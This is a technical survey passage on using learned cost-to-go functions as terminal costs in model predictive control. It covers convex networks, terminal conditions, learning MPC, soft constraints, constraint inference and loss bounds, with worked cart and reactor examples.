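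A one-step controller can sometimes tolerate substantial error in V̂. Orrico and colleagues fitted V̂ for a chemical reactor with a time step of 3 seconds, then used it with a step of 0.1 seconds and raised the lower limit on the scaled temperature from 0.45 to 0.64. V̂ still approximated the cost-to-go of the original problem, but the controller handled both changes in simulation. This is probably because their stage cost multiplies the squared input by only 0.0001. The cost of the current state is the same for every input, so the choice of input depends almost entirely on how V̂ ranks the next states, and the scale of V̂ matters little.

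### What a solver needs from V̂

Jordana and colleagues control six joints of a robot arm over a ten-step horizon, so each plan contains sixty numbers, too many to try every combination. Their solver instead uses sequential quadratic programming (SQP). In each iteration, it approximates the dynamics and constraints as linear and the cost as quadratic near the current plan, then solves this simpler problem to improve the plan. The quadratic approximation requires the gradient of V̂, which gives its slope in every direction, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature.

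Many neural networks do not provide usable first and second derivatives. A network with the common ReLU activation, max(0, z), is made of linear pieces. Its slope jumps where two pieces meet, and it has no curvature within each piece. The SQP solver of Jordana and colleagues could not handle such a network, so they used tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation, and penalised large weights during training. Without that penalty, the network overfitted and the solver's number of iterations grew uncontrollably.

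Smooth activations are not always enough to make the solver converge. In *AC4MPC*, Reiter, Ghezzi and colleagues trained value functions by trial and error in simulation and used them to plan for a simulated car that had to overtake two slower ones. They also chose tanh, and they replaced the Hessian of V̂ with a diagonal matrix of small entries to make the solver more robust. In the overtaking task, the solver still failed to converge properly until they multiplied V̂ by 0.1.

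Such a repair changes the objective. In the small system, it would replace 1.618 with 0.1618, so the planned stage costs would count ten times as much relative to the costs after them. The one-step controller's input at x = 1 would shrink from −0.62 to −0.14. A long horizon reduces the effect because less of the total cost then depends on V̂.

Even with accurate gradients, a gradient-based solver stops at the first local minimum it reaches. Reiter and colleagues demonstrated this with a vehicle that has to climb a snowy hill and must first back away to gain speed. They tested the planner with a learned V̂, with a learned policy that supplied the starting guess, and with both. Either one alone improved only slightly on plain MPC, but the two together outperformed every other method in the comparison. The arm described earlier got over the rod with V̂ alone, from the same starting guess that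 had left plain MPC stuck, so how much the starting guess matters depends on the task.

A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If the objective and the set of admissible plans are both convex, every local minimum is a global one, and the starting guess affects only the computing time.

### Quadratic functions and flat bottoms

The simplest convex choice is a quadratic function, V̂(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P makes it positive everywhere except at the target. This gives the solver an exact gradient, 2Px, and a constant Hessian, 2P. The true cost-to-go has exactly this form when the dynamics are linear, the stage cost is quadratic and there are no limits. Engineers call that problem the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) and compute P from a matrix equation, just as p² = p + 1 gave 1.618 above. Lawrence and colleagues describe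 the standard use in MPC, where the planner enforces the limits over a short horizon and the LQR cost represents all costs after it.

Constraints can give the cost-to-go a shape that a quadratic function cannot match. Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke (2023), in *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control*, fit more flexible convex functions instead. They warn that a convex function can have a small fitting error and still have a flat bottom, for example because the fit replaces the gentle curve around the target with a straight line. The next state can then lie anywhere on the flat part without changing the estimated cost.

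In the small system, suppose V̂ is 0 for all x between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, a one-step controller minimises u² plus a term that is 0 for every small input, so it chooses u = 0. The system stays at 0.5, never reaching the target, and incurs a cost of 0.25 at every step. After two steps the total cost is 0.50, which already exceeds the optimal total of 0.40 from this state. The fitting error that causes this failure is small in absolute terms, since the true value at 0.5 is only 0.40.

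Turan and colleagues repair this by adding a strictly convex term:

V̂(x) = V̂learned(x) + xᵀPx.

The designer chooses P first and then fits the learned part to what remains. A simple choice for P is the matrix from the stage cost. In the example, this adds x² to the flat function. The controller then applies u = −0.25 at x = 0.5, halves the distance to the target at every step, and incurs a total cost of 0.417, 3% above the optimum. If P is instead the LQR matrix, the added term is 1.618x², and the controller is exactly optimal near the target.

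The added term must not exceed the true cost-to-go. If it did, the learned part would have to bend downwards to compensate, which a convex function cannot do. The LQR cost meets this condition because dropping limits can only lower the best achievable cost, as with 161.8 and 394.6 above. Turan and colleagues prove that this also holds for uncertain systems whose disturbances average to zero. They then prove that, wherever no limit is active around the target, the true cost-to-go equals the LQR cost plus a constant, so the learned part only has to be constant there for the controller to choose exactly the right inputs. They support the repair with these proofs and an illustration of the flat bottom, but did not run the same network with and without the added term.

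### Why the weights of a convex network must be non-negative

The learned part can be an input-convex neural network, a design introduced by Amos, Xu and Kolter (2017), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. Each layer computes

z(i+1) = g(W z(i) + A x + b),

where z(i) is the output of the previous layer, x is the network's original input and g is the activation. The network is convex in x if all entries of W are non-negative and g is convex and never decreases. The proof uses two facts. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and a convex function remains convex after passing through a convex activation that never decreases. Starting from the first layer, each layer therefore passes convex functions on to the next.

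A single negative weight in W can make the network's output non-convex. For example, max(0, x) is convex, but a weight of −1 flips it upside down, and max(0, 1 − max(0, x)) is not convex. This second function equals 1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 1. At x = 0 it is still 1, which is above the line between those two points, whose height there is 0.5. A convex function never rises above such a line.

The entries of A may have either sign, because a linear function of x is convex whichever way it slopes. Amos and colleagues connect x directly to every layer because non-negative weights make it harder for hidden units to copy the input and pass it on, as they would in an ordinary network. ReLU is allowed because it is convex and never decreases, but tanh is not convex and would break the proof. With ReLU, the solver must minimise a function made of flat pieces, whose lowest point usually lies on an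 edge where the gradient is not zero.

Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to the model of the dynamics. Since a planner feeds the output of one step into the next, they require every weight to be non-negative, including those in A. They give the network both u and −u so that it can still represent decreasing functions. For example, |u| equals −u + 2·max(0, u), which needs a weight of −1. With a second input v = −u, it becomes v + 2·max(0, u), and all weights are positive. They also prove that such networks can approximate any convex function with bounded slope on a bounded region as closely as desired. The networks may fit non-convex functions less well, but in their simulations the benefit of an easily solved problem outweighed the poorer fit. In locomotion tasks, their controller scored over 10% higher than a leading model-based method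 and needed a fifth of the computing time.

Convexity also restricts how V̂ can extrapolate. A convex function with its minimum at the target never decreases along a straight line away from the target. It therefore cannot have a separate local minimum in a region without data, like the one at the dead-end siding, where the value was too low. It can still rise too slowly, as 1.618x² does.

Restricting the learned cost-to-go to be convex is correct if the dynamics are linear and the stage cost and constraints are convex, because the true cost-to-go is then convex too. It is wrong if a robot has to get round an obstacle. The detour is longest directly behind the obstacle, and a step to either side shortens it, so the true cost-to-go has a ridge there that no convex function can reproduce. Amos and colleagues propose networks that are convex in only some of their inputs, so an estimate Q̂(x,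 u) can be convex in the control input u and have any shape in the state x. If the constraints on u are also convex, choosing u is a convex problem in every state.

### One step instead of five or six

Turan and colleagues tested their design on two simulated reactors with uncertain disturbances. The first has two state variables. The full controller plans five steps ahead and considers four possible disturbances at each step, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 scenarios. A one-step controller considers only four next states. Turan and colleagues solved the shortened planning problem from 400 states on a grid and fitted two kinds of convex function to the results.

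One learned cost-to-go was a small convex network with a single hidden layer of 20 units, and the other was an interpolation that takes the highest of 400 planes, one for each training point. The interpolation had slightly smaller errors, but each plane adds an inequality for every next state, or 1,600 in all. The solver ran about ten times faster than the full controller with the interpolation and about a thousand times faster with the network.

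Two simulated runs compared the controller that used the network with a one-step controller that used only the LQR term. When the system started near the limits, the controller with the network brought it to the target. The controller with only the LQR term held the system at a limit for longer and had not brought it to the target after 60 steps. When the system started near the target, the two controllers produced identical trajectories, as the proof implies.

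The controller with the network exceeded a state limit at one step. Turan and colleagues had made the state limits soft constraints with a penalty weight of 10,000 and fitted a separate term for states from which the limits cannot be satisfied. They attribute the violation to errors near the edge of the feasible region. A learned feasibility term therefore does not enforce a limit as a hard constraint does.

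The second reactor has four state variables, a six-step horizon and 256 scenarios, and the training grid has 625 states. The input ranges from −2 to 2. With the convex network, the average error in the chosen input was very small, although some errors reached 0.15. The researchers then trained on random subsets of the grid to see how much data each design needs:

- The convex network already performed fairly well with 50 training points, and its results varied much less from one subset to another than those of an ordinary network.
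- The ordinary network, also used as a cost-to-go in the one-step problem, needed about 400 points to perform well.
- A network that imitated the full controller's inputs directly had a lower average error at first, but was worse than both cost-to-go networks at 400 points.

The imitating network has to learn everything from examples, while the one-step controller already contains the model, the stage cost and the limits. The results are good evidence that convexity reduces the data needed if the true problem is convex. However, the simulated plant was identical to the controller's model, and the researchers measured the errors at states on the training grid, so the results provide little evidence about states beyond the grid or a plant that differs from the model.

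### Squared residuals and sampled plans

A robot among obstacles needs a V̂ that is not convex but still gives the solver usable curvature. Jordana and colleagues obtain one by writing V̂ as half the squared length of a vector,

V̂(x) = ½‖r(x)‖²,

where r is a network with several outputs. V̂ can then never be negative, which is correct for a sum of non-negative costs. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of r. The gradient of V̂ is Jᵀr. For the Hessian they use the Gauss–Newton approximation JᵀJ, which leaves out all second derivatives of the network. It saves computing time and is never negative in any direction, so the quadratic approximation cannot curve downwards.

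For a single output r(x) = sin x, the exact curvature of V̂ at x = 1 is cos²(1) − sin²(1) = −0.42, so a quadratic approximation with this curvature has no minimum. Gauss–Newton instead gives a curvature of cos²(1) = 0.29. This approximation is accurate where r is close to zero, as it should be near the target, or close to linear. It guarantees well-behaved iterations, but V̂ itself can still have several local minima.

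Sampling planners don't use derivatives, so they can handle a V̂ with kinks. They draw many random input sequences, simulate each with the model, add V̂ at the final state to the accumulated cost, and favour the sequences with the lowest totals. Crestaz and colleagues use such a planner for a four-legged robot. Jordana and colleagues suggest sampling planners for networks that their own solver could not handle.

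These planners have more difficulty with hard constraints. A planner can discard sampled plans that violate a constraint, but in a narrow passage few or none may remain. Some planners also average the best samples, and averaging a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right may produce a plan that hits the obstacle. In assignment problems, such as matching drivers to passengers, V̂ only adds a number to each option, and the solver doesn't need the slope of V̂ either.

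### From sampled problems to a robot arm

Jordana and colleagues trained their networks by *value iteration*, which builds up the cost-to-go in rounds:

1. Start with V̂ = 0.
2. Sample states, solve a short constrained problem from each with the current V̂ as terminal cost, and record the optimal totals.
3. Fit V̂ to these totals, with an extra penalty that pulls V̂ towards zero at the goal.
4. Return to step 2.

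With ten-step problems, V̂ approximates the cost of the next ten steps after one round and the next thirty steps after three rounds. Where random sampling would cover the state space poorly, the sample also included the states that the controller visited when run from the randomly sampled states.

In theory, value iteration converges if the solver finds the global minimum each time, but a gradient-based solver cannot guarantee this. Longer horizons require fewer iterations but create more local minima where the solver can get stuck. The researchers therefore tuned the horizon length by trial and error.

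The first test was the pendulum with limited torque, which has to swing back and forth several times before it can stand upright. Training used 500 sampled states per round for 1,000 rounds and took under three minutes. Lengthening the horizon from one step to twenty reduced the total cost from 4.57 to 4.41, less than 4%, so V̂ was already good enough for a one-step controller, and the longer plans corrected small errors. In a second test, a point had to move round an obstacle to a target, and it got stuck in a corner of the obstacle unless the controller used V̂.

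The researchers then investigated where the remaining error comes from. For a simulated KUKA arm without constraints, they could compute nearly exact values by planning 200 steps ahead. They trained one network by value iteration and another directly on these values, using 100,000 trajectories. In 1,000 simulated runs from random states, the two networks gave similar costs, and both improved with a longer horizon. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the network's limited capacity, and little from value iteration.

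For the real arm, the network also took the target position and the rod's pose as inputs, so one V̂ could work for many scenes. The researchers enclosed the arm in simple capsule shapes and required minimum distances from the capsules to the rod and the table, which gave 14 collision constraints. In each of 500 training rounds, they sampled 1,000 combinations of state, target and rod pose, solved five-step problems and ran the controller for up to 60 steps. Training took 3 hours and 20 minutes on ordinary processors. During operation, the planner looked ten steps ahead, twice as far as in training, with at most six solver iterations per plan. A simple feedback loop running 1,000 times a second kept the joints close to the plan.

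These data came from sampled problems rather than an operating log, so the researchers could choose which problems to include. Random sampling produced mostly easy problems in which the solver found a path without help, so they rejected those in which the arm's tip and the target were both above the rod. They also discarded problems that started in a collision or had an unreachable target.

In training, the rod's positions filled a 10-centimetre cube and its orientation varied only slightly. When the rod was turned beyond that range, the arm stayed essentially free of collisions but no longer reliably got around the rod. The researchers showed this in a video but did not report how often the arm succeeded, so the result shows that this can happen but not how quickly V̂ becomes less useful. The constraints still held because the controller measured the rod's actual pose and used its model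 to compute the distances to the rod. V̂ received the same pose but had not been trained to estimate the cost of reaching the target with the rod at that angle.

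## How constraints shape the cost-to-go and keep the controller feasible

The solver checks the constraints only over the next H steps, but the true cost-to-go also depends on the constraints at every later step. Suppose a warehouse cart is approaching a loading dock and must not go past it. In each time step, the cart can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. Each step costs 1, and the task ends when the cart stands still at the dock. From six cells away at speed 2, the fastest sequence of speeds is 3, 2, 1, 0, so the cost-to-go is 4.

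If the cart is two cells from the dock at speed 3, it has not broken any limit yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Even with full braking, it reaches the dock at speed 2 and overshoots at speed 1 one step later. The cost-to-go in this state is infinite because no admissible continuation exists. One cell further back, at the same speed, the cost-to-go is 3. A neural network returns a finite value for both states, and probably a similar one, because they are neighbours. The optimisation problem therefore includes the separate condition x(H) ∈ Ω, which makes every plan end in a state with a finite cost-to-go.

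### An old value under a new limit

Now suppose the site manager marks a pedestrian crossing over the dock cell and the cell before it, and limits the speed there to 1. The cart is again six cells away at speed 2, and its controller still uses the cost-to-go from before the change:

| Next speed | Next state | Total under the old limits | Total with the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 cells away, speed 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | infinite |
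| 2 | 4 cells away, speed 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 1 | 5 cells away, speed 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

A one-step controller with the old values chooses speed 3, which is allowed because the cart is still outside the crossing. One step later, the lowest speed the cart can reach is 2, which is too fast for the crossing, so the solver finds no admissible input. The controller has lost recursive feasibility even though it enforced every constraint. With H = 2, it would have rejected speed 3, because even the plan "3, then 2" breaks the new limit in its second step. The controller needs a longer horizon to detect the same problem when the cart is faster.

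A new limit can raise the optimal cost-to-go but never lower it, so a value learned before the change can be an underestimate. Lifting a limit can make the old value an overestimate, and the controller may miss savings that are now available. In the reactor of Orrico and colleagues, the old values probably still gave a good ranking of the next states after the limit changed. At the crossing, the ranking changes because the state that used to be best has become a dead end.

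### Terminal conditions

For most systems nobody can compute Ω exactly. The classical theory of MPC uses a smaller *terminal set* in its place, together with a simple backup controller K that works inside it. Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, list the standard conditions. Every state in the terminal set must satisfy the state limits, and from each of them K must choose an admissible input that leads to another state in the set. This property is called *invariance*. The terminal cost must also fall by at least the stage cost at each step under K:

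V̂(x⁺) − V̂(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, K(x)), with x⁺ = f(x, K(x)).

The real controller never has to apply K. The backup only proves that the plan can continue.

Recursive feasibility follows from shifting the plan by one step. Suppose the solver has found inputs u(0), …, u(H−1) that lead to a state x(H) in the terminal set. The controller applies u(0), and if the model is right, the system moves to the predicted state x(1). From there the sequence u(1), …, u(H−1), K(x(H)) is admissible, because all but its last input come from the old plan and the last input keeps the system in the terminal set. The optimization problem at x(1) therefore has at least one solution, though the solver may find a better one.

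The same shifted plan shows that the system is stable. Let J(x) be the lowest planned cost from x. The shifted plan drops the stage cost that the controller has just paid, and adds one more step at the end, so its cost is

J(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [ ℓ(x(H), K(x(H))) + V̂(f(x(H), K(x(H)))) − V̂(x(H)) ].

The decrease condition makes the bracket zero or negative, so J(x⁺) ≤ J(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)). The planned cost therefore falls at every step by at least the stage cost. Since J cannot drop below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero. If the stage cost is zero only at the target, the system converges to it. Summing the inequality over a run also shows that the total cost is at most the initial planned cost.

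The earlier system with next state x + u, stage cost x² + u² and inputs between −1 and 1 shows how restrictive these conditions can be. The backup u = −0.618x respects the input limit for x between −1.618 and 1.618. In that range, V̂ = 1.618x² falls by 1.382x² per step, which equals the stage cost, so both conditions hold. At x = 10, the strongest admissible input lowers V̂ by only 30.7, while the stage cost is 101. The terminal set for this V̂ therefore cannot include x = 10, and a plan starting there needs nine steps to reach the set. The one-step controller still chose the right inputs at x = 10, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

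Recorded runs can be used to enlarge the terminal set. If a run reached the target without violating a constraint, its states form an invariant set, with the recorded inputs as the backup. The exact cost-to-go along the run satisfies V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + V(x⁺), which is the decrease condition with equality. Storing these exact costs in a table preserves this property, which a fitted V̂ generally loses.

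### Learning MPC

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, turned this observation into a method for tasks that a system repeats from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track. It needs one successful run to begin with, which can be slow. For a race car, they suggest following a path at very low speed. Each repetition then works as follows:

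1. Store every state from all runs that reached the target within the limits.
2. Give each stored state the sum of the costs from there to the end of its run. If several runs passed through the same state, keep the lowest sum. All other states get an infinite cost.
3. At each time step, find the best H-step plan that satisfies the constraints and ends exactly in a stored state, with that state's cost as the terminal cost.
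4. Apply the first input and plan again. When the run is complete, add it to the store.

Step 2 uses the same sums as Monte Carlo estimation, but it does not average them or extrapolate to other states. In a deterministic system, each sum is a cost the controller can achieve again by repeating the recorded inputs.

Suppose the heavy cart starts at rest six cells from the dock, without the crossing. A cautious first run at speed 1 takes seven steps, the last of them to stop. With H = 2, the best first plan of the second run has a cost of 7. After one step, the cart is five cells away at speed 1. The controller can now plan speeds 2 and 1, which bring the cart to a state two cells from the dock with a stored cost of 3, so the planned cost is 5. One step later, the planned cost is 3. The cart uses the speeds 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and needs five steps, the optimum. It passes through states that the first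 run never visited, although each plan ends in a state from that run.

With H = 1, the next state must be a stored state, so the cart repeats the cautious run forever, at a cost of 7. A longer horizon gives the controller more freedom to leave the stored states in the middle of a plan.

The proof that the total cost never rises from one run to the next has two parts. First, the controller could plan to copy the first H steps of the previous run, after which the stored cost is at most the cost of the rest of that run, so the lowest planned cost at the start is at most the previous run's total. Second, by the decrease argument above, the new run's total is at most this planned cost. In the cart example, the cost so far plus the planned remaining cost goes from 7 to 6 to 5 and then stays at 5.

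Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a simulated system with position and speed as its state, an input between −1 and 1 and a four-step horizon. The cost fell from 57.20 in the first run to 49.93 in the second and 49.92 in the third. After nine repetitions, the trajectory matched the separately computed optimum almost exactly. In a second simulation, a car had to drive round an obstacle and stop at a target as quickly as possible. It took 39 time steps in the first run, then 21, 18, 17 and finally 16. A standard solver that started from the final trajectory found no improvement, which confirms that the trajectory is locally optimal, though another route round the obstacle could still be faster.

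The guarantees assume that the model predicts the next state exactly, that nothing disturbs the system, and that the start, the costs and the limits stay the same. The first run can come from an operating log, because the proof does not depend on who produced it. The limits can change between runs if the analyst updates the store. After the manager marks the crossing, the analyst has to delete the cart's fast run because it enters the crossing at speed 2. The cautious run obeys the new limit and its costs are still exact, so the controller can start improving on it again.

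### Interpolating between stored states

Making a plan end in exactly one of the stored states creates a combinatorial problem, which is slow to solve even for linear dynamics. If the dynamics are linear and the constraints and stage cost are convex, the controller can also use weighted averages of stored states. Rosolia, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties*, describe this version. The terminal set is the *convex hull* of the stored states, meaning all their weighted averages, and the terminal cost of a state is the lowest weighted average of stored costs that produces it:

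V̂(x) = min over weights γᵢ ≥ 0 of Σ γᵢ Jᵢ, subject to Σ γᵢ xᵢ = x and Σ γᵢ = 1.

Here xᵢ is a stored state and Jᵢ its recorded cost-to-go. In the small system above, suppose a run went from 2 to 1 to 0 with inputs of −1. The recorded costs are 7 at x = 2, 2 at x = 1 and 0 at the target. At x = 1.5 the interpolated cost is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. Averaging the recorded inputs in the same way takes the system from 1.5 to 0.5 to 0 at a cost of 3.75, and the true optimum is 3.64. The interpolated cost is therefore an upper bound on the optimal cost that the controller can always meet, and it contains no optimistic error.

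This fails when the admissible states do not form a convex set, for example around a pillar.

A cost that never rises can still stop falling before it reaches the optimum, as it did for the cart with H = 1. Rosolia and Borrelli ruled this out for strictly convex problems, but only under a condition that fails whenever an input is at its limit. Rosolia, Lian and colleagues replaced it with a weaker condition for linear systems with quadratic costs. It requires the equations and active limits along the trajectory to be linearly independent over a horizon of H − 1 steps. If this holds, every run costs strictly less than the one before until the trajectory is optimal for the infinite-horizon problem. An engineer can check the condition after convergence by computing the rank of a matrix, and choose a longer horizon if the check fails.

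### When disturbances enter

When disturbances are random, a state can be unsafe even if the cart has passed through it safely before. On its fast run, the cart enters the last cell before the dock at speed 2 and brakes just in time. If a wheel slips there on a later run, the cart overshoots.

In *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019) store each visited state and compute all the states that the system could reach from it over the horizon under any disturbance within a known bound. They add these reachable states to the terminal set. Each plan consists of feedback rules instead of fixed inputs, so later inputs can respond to disturbances. In the last part of the plan, the controller may switch to a backup policy built from earlier data, which keeps the system in the terminal set under any disturbance within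 that bound.

The constraints then hold for every disturbance within the bound. The cost guarantee is weaker than before. An upper bound on the cost of an imagined run without disturbances never rises from one repetition to the next, but the cost of an actual run may. The method also needs exact linear dynamics and a lot of computation. If the set of possible disturbances has four corners, the reachable set five steps ahead has up to 4⁵ = 1,024 corners.

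A recent version, *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026), handles nonlinear systems with random disturbances but gives up exact constraint enforcement. Its sampling planner adds a penalty when a plan leaves the admissible states or ends outside the convex hull of earlier successful runs. In simulations, a high fixed penalty made the car slow and a low one made it unsafe, so the controller tries many penalty weights in parallel at each time step. It then takes the lowest-cost plan that violates no constraints, or the plan with the smallest violation if every plan violates one. The terminal cost is the mean of a cost-to-go distribution that a network learns for each state.

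In simulated racing with noisy measurements and inputs, the controller completed all 150 repetitions without leaving the track and kept reducing its lap time. An earlier sampling-based version, ABC-LMPC, often crashed about halfway through, and the original method did not get past five repetitions without a crash. The researchers then tested the controller on a one-fifth-scale car driving on grass, with an imperfect model and satellite positioning. The first lap took 52.13 seconds at a reference speed of 2 metres per second. Over later repetitions, the car's average speed rose by 75%, to as much as 3.5 metres per second. ABC-LMPC again crashed before converging.

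These results are good evidence that the approach tolerates realistic noise and model error, but they do not replace the lost guarantee. The convex hull of past states need not be invariant for a nonlinear car, and the controller may choose a plan that violates a constraint when it finds no better one. The training data also contain only successful runs, so the learned mean is too optimistic about states that sometimes lead to a crash. If one run in ten crashed from a given state, the mean would reflect only the other nine.

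### Putting the limits into the value

Penalties can also go into the cost-to-go. This helps when the hardware is too slow to plan many steps ahead, because a one-step controller with a good V̂ has to choose only one input. However, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues point out that such a controller can violate state limits if it enforces only the input constraints and V̂ comes from a problem with hard state constraints. The objective in that problem contains no cost for crossing a limit, so the fitted V̂ does not penalise it.

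They instead fit V̂ to a problem with soft constraints and a safety margin. If each limit is 1, the planner that generates the training data aims to stay below 1 − η, and every unit of excess adds a large penalty ρ. A state beyond the real limit exceeds the tightened one by more than η, so its cost-to-go is above ηρ. Let ε be the largest error of V̂ and V_max the highest cost-to-go among states from which a plan can stay within the tightened limits. The main condition for safety is

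ηρ ≥ V_max + 4ε.

In a state that needs no penalty, V̂ is at most V_max + ε. A one-step controller that minimises an imperfect V̂ can raise it by at most 2ε in the next state, to V_max + 3ε. The true cost-to-go there is then at most V_max + 4ε, which is too low for a state beyond the real limit. A second condition requires the stage cost to exceed 2ε in states that need a penalty but still lie within the real limits, so that V̂ falls again and the errors do not accumulate.

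For a simulated mass on a spring, the researchers chose η = 0.3 and ρ = 1,000, which gives ηρ = 300, and they bounded V_max by 154. The main condition then allows errors up to 36.5, while the second allows only about 0.25. They trained two networks on 729 states, one for the ordinary cost and one for the penalty, because a single network has difficulty with a function that steepens suddenly at the limit. The validation error on 1,000 random states was about 0.0011, and the controller needed about a millisecond to compare 100 possible inputs. The simulated runs stayed within the limits, but the theorem requires an error bound for every relevant state, and a random sample can miss the state with the largest error.

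The size of the penalty matters even when V̂ is exact. In another of their examples, the one-step controller used the exact soft-constrained cost-to-go with a penalty weight of only 5, and it left the admissible region. Ordinary MPC with hard constraints stayed inside from the same starting state. A sufficient safety margin might also have prevented the violation that Turan and colleagues saw with their learned feasibility term, though it would have raised costs somewhat.

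### Training with penalties, operating with hard constraints

A designer can also use penalties only during training and enforce hard constraints during operation. Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, do this for a walking robot. They run recorded inputs through the planner's simplified model and add up the planner's stage costs and terminal cost. Then they adjust the model and the cost weights until the total matches the long-run cost measured in the recorded run. They never have to solve an MPC problem during training, which saves a lot of computation.

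The simplified model may predict that a recorded movement breaks a limit even if the actual movement did not. With hard constraints, the predicted cost would then be infinite and useless for training. Replacing the hard constraints with a penalty during training keeps the cost finite but too high, and training then corrects the model or the weights. In operation, the planner uses the adjusted model and costs with hard constraints again.

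Cai and colleagues compared this controller with a manually tuned one on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that was pushed several times while walking. Over six trials, the largest tracking error after a push fell by 4.8%, and the average settling time fell from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds (standard deviation 0.010 for both controllers). Overall tracking error fell by only 1.3%. The terminal weights grew considerably during training, which suggests that the original planner gave too little weight to costs beyond its horizon. The researchers prove that the training procedure converges, but not that the constrained problem always has a solution during operation.

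A value function trained with penalties can leave the controller stuck. Suppose a cart must reach a dock two steps ahead, but the direct route crosses a restricted cell and the detour takes nine steps. Each step costs 1, and crossing the restricted cell added a penalty of 3 in training, so the learned cost-to-go at the cart's position is 2 + 3 = 5. At the first cell of the detour it is 6, because turning back and crossing the restricted cell costs 1 + 5, while completing the detour costs 8.

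During operation, the cart cannot enter the restricted cell. A one-step controller compares waiting, at 1 + 5 = 6, with starting the detour, at 1 + 6 = 7, so it waits at this step and every later one. The problem stays feasible and no constraint is violated, but the cart never arrives. No admissible input lowers the learned value, so the decrease condition fails at the state where the cart is waiting.

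With a penalty above 7, the direct route would have a higher total cost than the detour in training too, and the learned values would match the hard-constrained ones along the detour. Such a penalty is called *exact* in optimisation theory. With the original penalty of 3, the controller needs a horizon of at least five steps for the detour to look clearly better than waiting. An engineer can check for this fault before deployment by testing at many states whether at least one admissible input lowers V̂ by the stage cost. A failed test shows where the standard guarantee no longer applies, but does not prove that the controller will get stuck.

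### Limits that nobody recorded

Operators often obey rules that appear in neither the model nor the log. Suppose the drivers of the heavy cart have always slowed to speed 1 at a pedestrian crossing that the analyst doesn't know about. From six cells away at speed 2, they use the speeds 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, for a logged cost of 5. A controller with a correct model instead chooses 3, 2, 1, 0, which has a cost of 4, and drives through the crossing at speed 2. Its V̂ may match every recorded total, and its plan violates none of the constraints it was given.

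Learning MPC offers only partial protection. With H = 2, every plan must end in a recorded state two steps ahead, which in this example is enough to keep the cart to the drivers' speeds. With H = 3, the plan 3, 2, 1 ends in a recorded state, at the dock at speed 1, but the cart breaks the rule on the way. The method then stores this run as a success, so being in the crossing at speed 2 now counts as safe and later plans may end there.

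An analyst might try to infer the missing rule from the log, a task known as *constraint inference*, but safe data alone is not enough to identify the rule. A state may be absent because a rule forbids it, because the objective penalizes it, or because nobody needed to go there. The log is fully consistent both with a rule that forbids everything outside it and with no rule at all.

The analyst can narrow this down by assuming that the drivers wanted to minimise the recorded cost, so any faster route they did not take must break some rule. In the sequence 3, 2, 1, 0, the only states missing from the log are speed 3 at three cells from the dock and speed 2 at one cell. At least one of them must be forbidden, but this comparison does not show which. Suppose another driver, three cells away at speed 2, used the speeds 1, 1, 1, 0 although 2, 1, 0 would have been faster. The only unrecorded state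 in the faster sequence is speed 2 at one cell from the dock, so that state must be forbidden.

This reasoning depends on the drivers' skill. If the second driver was just being cautious, the analyst has inferred a rule that doesn't exist, and the new controller will be slower than necessary or may find no admissible plan. The analyst can allow for imperfect driving by counting only large differences in cost as evidence, but will then miss rules that raise the drivers' cost only slightly.

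Some rules can't be inferred from driving records, even those of perfect drivers. If a side aisle is closed to carts but was never the fastest way to the dock, every driver would have avoided it even without the rule. Once the operators move the dock or change the stage cost, the aisle may become the fastest route, and the controller will take it unless someone who knows the site has added the rule to the constraints.

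## How much control quality a value error can cost

A controller that always finds an admissible plan can still pay more than necessary, because errors in V̂ affect which admissible plan it picks. Its *loss* from a state is its total cost from there minus the optimal cost-to-go V⋆. Most proven limits on this loss depend on ε, the largest difference between V̂ and V⋆ in any state. For a one-step controller with discount factor γ, an exact model and an exact solver,

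loss ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit this bound to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 198ε.

A small example comes close to this limit. Suppose a cart stands at a shelf. Every time step costs 1, and waiting at the shelf adds 1.9. Moving to the dock and staying there adds nothing. With γ = 0.99, the true cost-to-go is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in both places. Let V̂ be 99 at the shelf and 101 at the dock, so ε = 1. The controller computes 2.9 + 0.99 · 99 = 100.91 for waiting and 1 + 0.99 · 101 = 100.99 for moving, so it waits. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the cart never leaves. Its total cost is 2.9/(1 − 0.99) = 290. An error of 1% in V̂ has therefore caused a loss of 190, because the controller repeats a decision that wastes 1.9 at every step.

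### Planning H steps ahead

For a planner with horizon H, Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound with three terms:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γᴴ) · [ C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε ].

C is the contribution of model error, ε_p is the most by which the solver's plan can exceed the cost of the best plan, and the last term is the value error. If the model and solver are exact, only the value term remains. It follows in three steps:

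1. With V̂ at the end, the controller's plan costs no more than the optimal one, because the solver chose it.
2. Replacing V̂ with V⋆ changes the cost of each plan by at most γᴴε, so the controller's plan is truly at most 2γᴴε worse.
3. Let L be the largest loss from any state. After H steps the controller plans again and loses at most L from there, discounted by γᴴ. Therefore L ≤ 2γᴴε + γᴴL, which gives L ≤ 2γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ).

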